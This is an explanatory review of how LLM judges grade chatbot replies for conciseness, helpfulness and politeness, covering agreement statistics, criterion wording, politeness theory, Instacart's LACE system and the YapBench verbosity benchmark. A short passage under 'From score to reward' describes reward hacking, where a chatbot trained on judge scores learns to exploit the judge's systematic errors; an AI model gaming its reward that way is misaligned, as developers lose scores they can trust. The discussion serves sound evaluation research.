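# Automated evaluation of conciseness, helpfulness and politeness in chatbot responses

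## What an LLM judge is and how its scores are checked

An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to grade a chatbot's replies. The developer supplies the user's question, the reply and a description of the quality to look for, and the judge returns a score, often with a short reason. Developers use LLM judges for qualities such as conciseness, helpfulness and politeness, which have no list of correct answers. The method became common from 2023, and researchers now use it in both computer science and the social sciences, as Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues note in *LLJ Cards* (2026).

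### Questions without an answer key

A program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but it can't check a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii in a comparable way. Two excellent posts may not share a sentence, so a program that compares each with a stored reference text will mark at least one of them down. Older automatic metrics have this weakness. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, dismissed them as ineffective for open-ended questions. Politeness is no easier to check against a template, because a reply can be courteous with or without an apology.

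People can judge such qualities, but they are slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, compared LLM graders with nonexpert human graders on school essays and biology answers. In several cases the best LLM grader was at least as accurate as the humans and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. The human group was a small pilot that the researchers call preliminary, but the savings are large enough to remain substantial even if the estimate is well off. Such savings matter because developers repeat their tests every time they change a product. Anthropic's engineers write in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that the first automated tests they added for Claude Code, a programming assistant, covered narrow matters such as concision.

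### One judging call

Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that a parcel is a week late and asks where it is. The chatbot apologises for the delay and says the parcel left the depot on Tuesday and should arrive by Friday. To find out whether replies like this are polite, the developer runs a script that puts the question and the reply into a prompt, along with the criterion (a sentence or two on what counts as polite), a scale from 1 to 5 and an instruction about the form of the answer. The script sends the prompt to an LLM, which acts as the judge. The judge might write that the reply apologises and gives a clear date but sounds a little abrupt, and then give it a 4. The script stores the score and repeats the process for a few hundred replies, and the developer uses the average.

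The prompt that Zheng and colleagues used to score single answers tells the model to act as an impartial judge and lists six factors to consider, including helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. It requests a short explanation, then a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets so that a program can find it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a prompt that requests only a whole number from 0 to 100 and forbids any explanation. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a service, now being withdrawn, that lets the developer pick the judge model, write the prompt and set the range. The service returns a number with a list of reasoning steps. If the judge's output is not a number, the service records a 0, so on a scale from 0 to 1 a formatting error by the judge gives the reply the lowest possible score.

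Asking for reasons lets the model work through the reply before scoring it and gives the developer an explanation to read. But a fluent reason is weak evidence that the score is right. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers about business etiquette in Japan and asked which was better. GPT-4 chose the first and called it more detailed. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the other answer, which was now first, and called that one more detailed.

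### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

The parcel example uses a pointwise score, a grade for one reply on its own. The etiquette example uses a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparisons can detect differences too small to change a score, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to vary less than scores if the developer switches to another judge model. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of chatbots. Six chatbots make 15 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. Comparisons also don't work when there is only one reply, as when a live product answers a customer.

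The order of the replies can also affect a judge's comparison. On pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the replies swapped, and count a win only if the same reply wins both times. Swapping doesn't remove the influence of features that a judge favours but that have no bearing on quality. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that such features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of pointwise scores.

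A developer must also decide how many qualities the judge should assess at once. A criterion is a single quality with the wording that defines it, and a rubric is a set of criteria, often weighted, that the judge applies together. Anthropic's engineers sketch a rubric for judging whether a chatbot handling a refund request showed empathy for the customer's frustration, explained the resolution clearly, and followed the shop's policy. The developer can then calculate a weighted total or require the reply to pass every criterion.

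Splitting a rubric into separate questions may not improve an LLM judge's grades. Dev and colleagues tested five ways of building an LLM grader, and the simplest, one prompt containing the whole rubric, came closest to the experts' grades. Grading each criterion separately did consistently worse. Their tasks were essays, biology and attempts to make chatbots misbehave, so the result may not apply to tone or brevity. The result also concerns the accuracy of the total score. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot became more polite or merely more helpful needs separate scores, and Zheng and colleagues conceded that they could not distinguish such qualities with their single score.

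### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of LLM judges. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories such as writing, roleplay and maths, and collected answers from six chatbots. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The often repeated claim that LLM judges reach "over 80% agreement" with people comes from this study.

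An LLM judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it stays close to the majority view. Suppose each person sides with the majority on 90% of questions and strays at random on the rest. Two such people will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a judge that always gives the majority view will agree with each of them 90% of the time. Zheng and colleagues interpret their own result this way.

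The agreement rate also depends on whether ties are counted. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with humans fell to 66% and agreement between humans fell to 63%. Random guessing would score about 33% with ties and 50% without them. When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's reasoning, and in 34% of cases the person was willing to change their vote.

### Agreement, kappa and rank correlation

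Percentage agreement, the measure behind these figures, is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and easy to misread, because some agreement comes from luck, and when nearly all replies deserve the same verdict, luck does most of the work. Take 100 replies that a human and a judge have each marked as polite or impolite:

| | Judge: polite | Judge: impolite | Total |
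|---|---|---|---|
| Human: polite | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Human: impolite | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 90 replies, which looks excellent. But each of them says "polite" 93% of the time. If they handed out their labels at random at that rate, both would say "polite" for about 86.5% of replies (0.93 × 0.93) and "impolite" for about 0.5% (0.07 × 0.07), so they would agree on 87% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, p_o, gets beyond the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

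kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the human and the judge had each called half of the replies polite, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. A program that printed "polite" every time would agree with the human on 93 replies, three more than the judge did, but its kappa would be exactly 0. The judge caught only two of the seven replies that the human found rude, and those are the ones a developer wants to catch.

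Raw agreement and kappa can differ on the same data when one rating dominates. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, includes a study where this happened, with 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, and used kappa because the researchers expected most verdicts to be negative. Kappa averaged 0.66 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge and the criterion.

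On a longer scale, such as 0 to 100, a judge and a human will rarely give exactly the same score, so researchers use rank correlation instead. The most common measure, Spearman's, ranks the replies by the human scores and by the judge's scores, then measures how similar the two rankings are. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. A judge that scores every reply ten points higher than the humans do still gets a perfect 1. That is fine for ranking chatbots, but it will mislead a developer who sends users only the replies that score above 70.

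All of these checks compare the judge with people, so the agreement between people needs reporting too. A judge that matches humans 70% of the time has done well if humans match each other 72% of the time, and poorly if they match 95% of the time. The human ratings can also be a flawed standard. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) traces a popular set of human ratings of summaries through several studies of LLM judges. The human raters had a definition of "fluency" and a scale from 1 to 5. One later study gave its judge no definition, and another wrote its own and used a scale from 1 to 3, but all of them used the human scores as the standard to match.

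### The same score again, or the right one

Repeatability is whether a judge gives the same reply the same score on a second reading. It depends a lot on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

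In measurement theory, repeatability is part of reliability, and a reliable instrument has little random error. A score is valid if it measures the intended quality, and systematic errors reduce validity. A judge that gave a point for every "please" would be perfectly reliable but would not measure politeness. Its scores might still correlate fairly well with human ratings if the polite replies in the test happened to contain the word.

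*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a judge can give nearly the same scores every time and still agree poorly with people. Two small judge models each scored 300 replies three times on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent one gave identical scores all three times to 97.3% of the replies, but its rank correlation with the average of nine human raters was only 0.258. The other judge's figures were 92.3% and 0.303. The human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly. Both models date from 2024 and the replies came from GPT-2, which is very weak by today's standards, so these results are a poor guide to current judges. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in newer models. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges they tested for consistency, at 0.992 out of 1, yet it reversed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs when the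 order of the two answers was swapped.

Reliability figures may also reflect the replies more than the judge. One common statistic measures how closely scores on a rubric's items rise and fall together across a set of replies. In an example from *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), it is 0.52, which looks mediocre, but a scorer that made no errors would get the same value on those replies.

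Validity is harder to test, and agreement with human ratings covers only part of it. A more direct test is to edit the replies and check how the verdicts change. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires a valid judge's verdict to stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and to change when a small edit does affect it. The paper tested seven judges. At settings where they scored 0.945 on the first requirement, they scored 0.319 on the second. A judge like that will look dependable in any test of repeatability but miss much of what a developer wants it to detect.

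### From score to reward

The judge's scores can also be used to train the chatbot. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the judge gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI and Microsoft have both sold services that work this way. The chatbot can learn to exploit any systematic error in the judge, which researchers call reward hacking.

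## How conciseness, helpfulness and politeness are written as criteria

A criterion can be a one-line question or a page of instructions, and developers either write their own or take one from a software library. Words such as "concise" and "helpful" have several everyday meanings, so unless the criterion specifies which one applies, the result depends on how the judge interprets them.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A customer writes that a refund is a week late and asks whether the shop has sent it. The shop's chatbot could send a short reply of 18 words:

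> Yes, we have already sent your refund out to you, so you should have it sometime quite soon.

Or it could send a long reply of 70 words:

> I'm very sorry your refund is late. We sent £40 to your Visa card on Monday, after a fault in our payment system held it up for a week. Banks take up to five working days, so it should arrive by next Monday. If it doesn't, you can reply here and we'll trace the payment. You don't need to send the order number again, because I've attached it to this chat.

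Each of the three qualities has a reasonable wording that favours the short reply and another that favours the long one:

| Quality | Wording of the criterion | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | The reply uses as few words as possible. | Short |
| Conciseness | The reply contains nothing that could go without losing information. | Long |
| Helpfulness | The reply answers the question and adds nothing else. | Short |
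| Helpfulness | The reply covers what the customer will need to know next. | Long |
| Politeness | The reply makes no demands on the customer. | Short |
| Politeness | The reply acknowledges the customer's trouble. | Long |

Most of the words in the short reply are unnecessary, since the customer would learn as much from the six words "Yes, you should have it soon". The long reply is almost four times as long, but little in it could be cut. It apologises and deals with the customer's likely next question, but it takes longer to read and tells the customer to write again if the money doesn't arrive. The replies and these verdicts are invented, and a real judge might disagree with some of the verdicts.

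### Conciseness

LangChain, an open-source library for building software on LLMs, has one of the shortest criteria: "Is the submission concise and to the point?" In the example in LangChain's *Criteria Evaluation*, a user asks a chatbot for 2+2, and it remarks that the question is elementary before answering that two and two is four. That answer is longer than necessary and full of removable words, so it fails under either meaning of "concise". The refund replies are harder to grade because the two meanings lead to opposite judgments.

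*LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from the testing-tool company Evidently AI, comes closer to the second meaning. Its sample prompt defines a concise text as one that delivers the key message "clearly and directly, without unnecessary words", and the judge labels each text "Concise" or "Verbose". The label depends on what counts as the key message. If it is only that the shop has sent the refund, most of the long reply is unnecessary.

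In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a longer criterion with a scale from 0 to 5. A reply earns a 5 if it delivers its message "without unnecessary verbosity" and a 0 if it is "overly wordy or includes redundant details". Neither description covers a reply that leaves out too much, so a bare "Yes" to the refund question would qualify for a 5.

The judge in this set-up also receives only the reply, not the question. It can detect repetition and padded phrasing, but it can't determine whether a detail was needed. For example, mentioning a Visa card is unnecessary if the customer only wants to know whether the money has gone out, but essential if the customer is wondering which account to check. Leaving out the question made sense for the researchers, who wanted a description of each reply's style to feed into a statistical model. A developer who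 used the same prompt to test a product would reward replies for omitting details the customer needed.

To compare two replies, Maia Polo and colleagues used a different prompt, which includes the question. They define concise as "clear and not verbose or excessive", and later tell the judge to look for important information that the replies left out. This guards against favoring a reply that only says "Yes", but the judge still has to decide how much a missing detail matters compared with an unnecessary sentence.

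Amazon's cloud service Bedrock has no separate metric for conciseness. AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* lists eleven built-in metrics for LLM judges, and length is a factor in only some of them. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* gives the full prompts for one judge model. One factor in the helpfulness prompt is whether the reply is "as concise as possible or as elaborate as necessary". Under the completeness prompt used without a reference answer, the judge should not penalise related information that the user didn't request, and the prompt for following instructions has a similar rule. A needless paragraph about the shop's returns policy could therefore lower the refund reply's helpfulness score without lowering the other two. If a developer averaged the three scores, the average would fall by only a third as much as the helpfulness score.

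### A verbosity scale that ran the wrong way

Some developers score verbosity instead of conciseness and must specify which end of the scale is good. Nvidia's HelpSteer2, a public dataset from 2024, contains chatbot replies that people rated from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It defines verbosity as the amount of detail in a reply relative to what the prompt asks for. A 4 for verbosity therefore means a lot of detail and, unlike a 4 for helpfulness, isn't always better than a lower score.

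An experiment in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) shows what can happen when a prompt blurs this difference. It tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could revise another model's judging prompt until the judge's scores matched the HelpSteer2 ratings. The deliberately bad starting rubric described six features of a helpful response, and only the name in the heading changed for each quality. For verbosity, the judge received a heading about verbosity, six criteria about helpfulness, and a scale from 0 ("worst") to 4 ("best"). In each of five rounds, the judge scored ten replies and Opus revised the rubric.

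The judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that the researchers had trained further to predict its own outputs. For one long reply, its reasoning included "4 is best (most verbose)", described the reply as quite verbose, and gave it a 4. In this run Opus was given only the judge's scores and one-sentence reasons, along with the human ratings, and it didn't identify this reading of the scale until the last round. It then rewrote the prompt to grade overall quality and added that a higher score does not mean more verbose.

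Opus was wrong to correct the judge's reading of the scale, which clashed with "best" and "worst" in the prompt but matched the direction of the human ratings. On 75 new replies, the final prompt had a mean squared error of 2.8, a typical miss of about 1.7 points on a scale only four points long. In a parallel run with the same judge, Opus worked from the judge's explanation of its scores. That explanation had the scale backwards, with very concise replies at 4, but Opus checked it against the human ratings and wrote a prompt in which higher scores meant more verbose replies. The mean squared error was 0.61, a typical miss of about 0.8 points.

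The direction of the scale doesn't explain the whole improvement. The better prompt also told the judge to choose 2 when uncertain, and most of the human ratings Opus had seen were 1 or 2. The comparison covers one quality and one random seed, and the researchers call it illustrative.

In another run, which used a judge with no extra training, Opus put the ideal score in the middle of the scale, with 0 for far too terse, 2 for the right length and 4 for badly padded. This removes the doubt about "best" but makes averages hard to interpret, because a chatbot that averages 2 might write replies of the right length, or it might be too terse half the time and padded the other half.

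### Helpfulness

Developers disagree about whether a reply has to be correct to count as helpful. In LangChain's *Criteria*, now part of the langchain-classic package, the criterion for helpfulness is whether a submission is "helpful, insightful, and appropriate", and a separate criterion covers whether it is "correct, accurate, and factual". The package's default for judges that give a single overall score, *DEFAULT_CRITERIA*, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, the same six factors as in the MT-Bench prompt, so accuracy and helpfulness share one score.

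The comparison prompt of Maia Polo and colleagues includes correctness in helpfulness, defining a helpful answer as one that "correctly responds to the prompt or follows the instructions". Evidently AI's sample prompt defines helpful replies as "clear, relevant, and actionable", with no mention of truth. HelpSteer2's human raters scored helpfulness and correctness separately, but the helpfulness score covers how helpful the reply is overall, so one factual error could lower both.

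Bedrock also has separate but overlapping metrics for helpfulness and correctness. Its helpfulness prompt lists twelve factors, one of which is whether the reply solves the user's task. A wrong answer to a maths problem doesn't solve the task, so it may lower both scores. For a request such as a birthday poem, the helpfulness score will depend little on facts.

Adding correctness to a criterion also doesn't give the judge a way to check it. If the shop never sent the refund, both invented replies are false, but the judge couldn't tell from the conversation. It would need the shop's payment records or a reference answer. Bedrock's correctness metric accepts a reference answer if the developer has one. The prompt AWS lists for cases without one still describes a correct reply as having the same meaning as "the reference response", which the prompt doesn't supply. The judge then has to rely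 on its own knowledge, which wouldn't include whether a shop refunded a particular customer.

Definitions of helpfulness also differ in whether the reply should serve the literal request or the need behind it. Two of the six criteria in Zeng and colleagues' rubric match these two views almost exactly. Under "directness", a helpful response answers the specific question without preamble or tangents, which favours the short refund reply. Under "thoroughness", it "anticipates follow-up questions", which favours the long one. Zeng and colleagues wrote these conflicts in on purpose and told the judge to use its best judgment when criteria conflicted, but ordinary criteria contain milder conflicts. Bedrock's definition covers "explicit and implicit expectations", and the prompt doesn't describe its highest grade, "above and beyond". A judge could easily reserve that grade for replies that do more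 than the user requested.

A judge that looks for the underlying need has to guess what it is. The customer who asks whether the shop has sent a refund may want a date, some reassurance or an apology. Under Maia Polo and colleagues' comparison prompt, asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request counts as more helpful than answering based on assumptions. But under Bedrock's completeness prompt, the judge should not penalise reasonable assumptions, and the lowest grade is for a reply that doesn't address the main request. A chatbot that often asks clarifying questions could therefore do well under the first prompt and badly under the second.

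### Politeness

Criteria usually treat politeness as a matter of degree, while linguists tend to describe it as a choice between strategies. The best-known theory, from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's book *Politeness* (1987), centers on face, the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. Requests, criticism and bad news threaten one or both, so speakers try to soften them.

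Suppose the shop needs the customer to send their bank details again. The theory's main strategies would produce messages like these, which are invented:

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on-record | Makes the request with no softening | "Send your bank details again." |
| Positive politeness | Shows warmth or common purpose | "Let's get your money to you. Send us your bank details and we'll do the rest." |
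| Negative politeness | Reduces the imposition | "Sorry to trouble you, but could you send your bank details again?" |
| Off-record | Hints and leaves the hearer to infer the request | "The bank details on your account seem to be out of date." |

Brown and Levinson expressed the seriousness of a threat to face as a sum:

W = D + P + R

Speakers normally soften an act more as its weight (W) increases. W rises with the social distance between speaker and hearer (D), the hearer's power over the speaker (P), and how large an imposition the act is in their culture (R). A shop's chatbot writes to strangers, so D stays fairly high, but R varies a lot. "We sent it on Monday" needs no softening, but "We lost your payment and can't refund you until June" does. Bluntness can also be right when speed matters more than face, as when a bank tells a customer to block a stolen card at once.

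To study which wordings people hear as polite, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) built the Stanford Politeness Corpus from more than 10,000 requests in discussions on Wikipedia and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Five people rated the politeness of each request. They rated requests with "could you" as more polite than those with "can you". Requests with "please" in the middle got higher ratings, but those that started with "please" got lower ones, perhaps because "Please send the form" sounds like an order. The corpus contains only requests, so it is a weaker guide to how a chatbot should apologise or deliver bad news.

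Evidently AI's example of a politeness criterion is "Is the response respectful and considerate?" The company offers its prompts only as illustrations, but the wording is typical, and it doesn't capture most of these distinctions. All four messages about bank details might pass. If a chatbot fails, the developer can't tell whether it was too cold, too familiar or too apologetic.

Readers can prefer a chatbot's response even when it uses the wrong politeness strategy. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) had people and three LLMs give feedback on someone's performance, such as a presentation, with instructions to be informative, kind or both. Human evaluators preferred the LLM's feedback in 66% of comparisons. But the LLMs relied heavily on negative politeness, such as hedging, even in situations where people mostly used positive politeness,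 such as compliments. The evaluators' votes did not reveal this difference, and a single politeness score would not have either. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may differ.

Bedrock's closest metric to politeness is "professional style and tone", which is a different quality. A judge could give the short refund reply a top grade on this metric because the reply suits a professional setting, even though it doesn't apologize to a customer who has waited an extra week.

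Standards of politeness also depend on language and culture. Brown and Levinson allowed for this in R, but critics thought the theory too closely reflected English-speaking habits. The linguist Sachiko Ide argued in 1989 that Japanese speakers often use honorifics because the relationship requires them, so the choice is much less strategic. French has a smaller version of this problem, since a shop's chatbot has to address the customer as the formal *vous* or the informal *tu*, and the right choice depends on the brand and its customers. The wording "respectful and considerate" doesn't specify which the judge should prefer. The raters for the Stanford corpus all lived in the United States, so their ratings don't show which is right in French. A developer working in several languages would need to write the local rule into each criterion and have native speakers check the results.

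### Grades, anchors and separate questions

After defining a quality, a developer has to decide how the judge should grade it. Evidently AI recommends a choice between two labels wherever possible. Two labels leave less room for disagreement than ten grades, but they hide improvement. If a chatbot cuts its replies from 400 words to 250, the judge may still label every reply "Verbose". A graded scale can register the change if the judge uses the grades consistently.

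Descriptions of the grades, known as anchors, help the judge tell one grade from another. Bedrock describes all five of its grades for professional tone. The middle one, for example, is for a "roughly even mix of professional and unprofessional elements". Bedrock's seven grades for helpfulness have names but no descriptions, so the judge has to infer the difference between "somewhat helpful" and "very helpful". The anchors for tone are also incomplete, because they describe how much of the reply is professional without explaining what "professional" means.

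More useful anchors name things a rater can look for. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) wrote such a rubric in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* for people rating LLM interpretations of interviews with teachers. For accuracy, an interpretation got a 1 or 2 if it distorted the meaning or captured only part of it, and a 4 or 5 if it was faithful. In the experiment of Zeng and colleagues, Opus eventually went further with the verbosity scale. The judge had to find at least two places where the reply repeated the same information before giving it a 3 or 4. That is much easier to apply than "too wordy", but a reply that included ten irrelevant facts without repeating any would get a 2.

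Worked examples can show the judge where the boundary between labels lies. Evidently AI advises developers to label a small, varied set of replies by hand before writing the prompt, because labelling forces them to decide which differences matter. In one of its own projects, the company decided that any extra suggestion, such as contacting a support agent, made an answer incorrect even if it contradicted nothing in the approved answer, though another team could reasonably have decided the opposite. Developers can use some of the labelled replies as examples in the prompt, but they then need other replies for testing. The examples should also vary in length and style, because if every polite example contains an apology, the judge may learn to look for apologies.

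The last decision is whether to put all the criteria into one call or give each its own. Evidently AI recommends separate evaluations for different qualities, such as tone and accuracy. Separate calls show the developer which quality is at fault, but they cost more because the judge has to process the conversation each time. Dev and colleagues' graders also gave more accurate totals with the whole rubric in one prompt.

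### Instacart's LACE

Wu's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* describes LACE (LLM-Assisted Chatbot Evaluation), a system that the grocery delivery company Instacart presented in 2025 for evaluating its customer-support chatbot. LACE judges whole conversations on five dimensions: query understanding, answer correctness, chat efficiency, client satisfaction and compliance. Each dimension contains several true-or-false criteria, and the system combines the results into a total for the conversation. Politeness is part of a professionalism criterion under compliance, and conciseness comes under chat efficiency. Part of helpfulness appears as "usefulness" under answer correctness, next to factual correctness and relevance to the context, but no single criterion covers all of it.

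Instacart's team tried finer scales and found that true-or-false answers were more consistent, matched human judgment better and needed less work on the prompts. The judge writes its assessment as ordinary text, and a separate step converts it into a structured record. The team separated these steps because a strict output format can worsen a model's reasoning, and because its best judge at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, didn't format its output reliably.

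The team compared three ways of reaching a verdict. In the simplest, the judge answers each criterion in one pass. In the second, it reviews its own verdict and may change it. The third is a debate in which one LLM plays a highly critical customer, another defends the chatbot, and a final LLM reads the conversation and both assessments before deciding. Human evaluators rated a selection of conversations on the same criteria to check the results. Where the evaluators disagreed with LACE, the team usually rewrote a definition or prompt, and occasionally replaced a criterion.

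LACE sometimes counted a single mistake under two criteria. In one conversation, a customer who had asked for a human representative changed their mind and wrote "Continue where we left off", but the chatbot repeated its previous message about waiting for a specialist. LACE marked the conversation down for both losing the context and inefficiency. Wu reports that LLMs have trouble clearly separating closely related criteria, so the team focuses on finding the main fault and reads the judge's explanations along with its verdicts.

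Politeness was one of the easy criteria. With the debate method, LACE reached what Wu calls near-perfect accuracy on professionalism, which covered tone and politeness, though the post doesn't give the number of conversations behind that figure. The criterion was also simpler than politeness as theorists describe it, since a support chatbot can meet it by keeping a courteous, businesslike tone. Criteria that depended on knowledge of the business were harder. For example, a customer might write that a shopper's card was declined and then mention their own digital wallet. The wallet is irrelevant because Instacart's shoppers pay with company cards, and the judge needs that context. The team added such facts to the prompts and reports over 90% accuracy.

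Conciseness was the hardest criterion to define. People disagreed about how brief a reply should be, and the LLMs were often stricter about length than the human evaluators. The team decided that refining the definition wasn't worth the effort, so it kept the criterion as a rough check for large or unexpected changes and worked on the chatbot's prompts and training instead.

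## Measuring conciseness by counting and compression

A program can measure part of conciseness without a judge. A word count alone isn't enough, because 50 words is long for an answer giving the boiling point of water and short for one explaining how to appeal against a tax bill, so a useful measure has to compare the reply with something. YapBench compares it with the shortest answer that would do, and ConCISE compares it with shortened versions of itself. Of the definitions in the refund example, YapBench is close to "as few words as possible" and ConCISE to "nothing that could go without losing information".

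### The minimal sufficient answer

*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) counted how often 14 models gave longer answers than necessary, and found that all of them did so on every dataset. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) created YapBench, described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, to measure how much longer the answers are. They used 304 English prompts that a very short reply can satisfy. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. They cut each answer until removing anything more would make it wrong or unclear, and they rewrote or dropped prompts when they kept disagreeing about the minimum.

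The prompts fall into three categories. Sixty are vague or meaningless messages, such as "fix this", a row of smileys or the number 42, for which the minimal answer is a brief request for clarification or an acknowledgement such as "OK." Another 126 are factual questions with one short answer. The remaining 118 ask for one line of code or one command.

The score for a reply is the number of characters beyond the minimal answer:

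YapScore = max(0, L − B)

L is the length of the reply and B is the length of the minimal answer, known as the baseline. For the question "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters including the space. Some invented replies would score as follows:

| Reply | Length | YapScore |
|---|---|---|
| George Orwell | 13 | 0 |
| George Orwell wrote 1984. | 25 | 12 |
| George Orwell, the pen name of Eric Arthur Blair, wrote 1984, which came out in June 1949. | 90 | 77 |
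| Orwell | 6 | 0 |
| Aldous Huxley | 13 | 0 |

The last reply is wrong but gets a perfect score, because YapBench doesn't check correctness. Borisov and colleagues left out the check because they expected almost any chatbot to get such easy questions right. The formula also turns every negative difference into 0, so a reply that is too short scores the same as one of the right length. "Orwell" leaves out little, but a reply of "OK." to a request for a command would also score 0.

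To rank chatbots, the researchers take each chatbot's median YapScore in each category and average the three medians to get its YapIndex. GPT-5, for example, had medians of 272.5 characters on vague messages, 8.5 on factual questions and 21 on one-line code, which gives a YapIndex of 100.7. The median keeps a few very long replies from dominating the result, but it also hides how long they are. When asked "Who discovered penicillin?", DeepSeek V3.2 named Alexander Fleming and then went on to cover the drug's development up to the 1945 Nobel Prize, yet that reply moves the median no more than one slightly over the typical length.

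### Results for 76 chatbots

The published ranking has 76 entries, covering 62 models, some of them tested with reasoning both on and off. The YapIndex ranged from 22.7 to 1,427. These are some of the results, in extra characters:

| Model | Vague messages | Factual questions | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
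| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

The briefest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was also one of the oldest. Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation between release date and YapIndex was only 0.21, so age explains about 4% of the variation. The ranking covers only models released by the end of 2025. Small gaps in it could be chance. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were ten characters apart, but their margins of error were about 17 and 29 characters.

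The category scores are more informative than the overall YapIndex. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast have almost the same YapIndex, but Opus was wordy on vague messages and Grok on factual questions. The average would mislead a developer whose customers mostly ask for facts. Reasoning had no consistent effect on the length of the visible reply, the only part YapBench counts. Turning it on halved DeepSeek V3.2's YapIndex, from 426 to 215, and tripled Qwen-Plus's, from 267 to 800.

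YapScore gives every extra character the same weight, whatever it contributes. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) sorted the text of 500 replies from older models to mostly factual questions by function. The minimal answer made up about 42% of the text, helpful additions 21%, irrelevant material 18% and explanations 11.5%. Conversational and polite phrases, such as "I hope that helps!", made up about 5%. Everything beyond the minimal answer would raise a YapScore, so a chatbot could get a better (lower) score by being less polite.

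Some extra text introduces errors. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, then wrongly added that Pluto has a larger diameter, although its own figures showed Pluto to be about half as wide. The reply's YapScore would have been nearly the same if the added sentence had been true.

Length also costs money, because developers usually pay for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model writes. Borisov and colleagues put the cost of unnecessary text at up to $2.71 per 1,000 prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. GPT-4 had the third-lowest YapIndex but was among the ten most expensive models on this measure because of its high price per token. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the average number of output tokens a model uses per task. This average is useful for budgeting but doesn't measure conciseness, since it has no baseline for how much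 text each task needs.

### Questions with longer answers

Most questions to a chatbot don't have a 13-character answer, and people would disagree about the minimum length for many of them. One alternative is to count claims instead of characters. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about UK government services, using reference answers that an LLM generated from the government's website. Another LLM splits the reply and the reference answer into separate claims, and the verbosity score is the number of claims in the reply minus the number in the reference. A reply with 14 claims and a reference with 9 would give a score of +5.

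A score below zero can indicate that a reply contains too little, but the score doesn't reliably detect omissions. A reply that leaves out three necessary facts and adds ten irrelevant ones still scores +7, and in an average over many questions, long replies can cancel out short ones. The reference answers also aren't minimal, since each is around 500 characters long.

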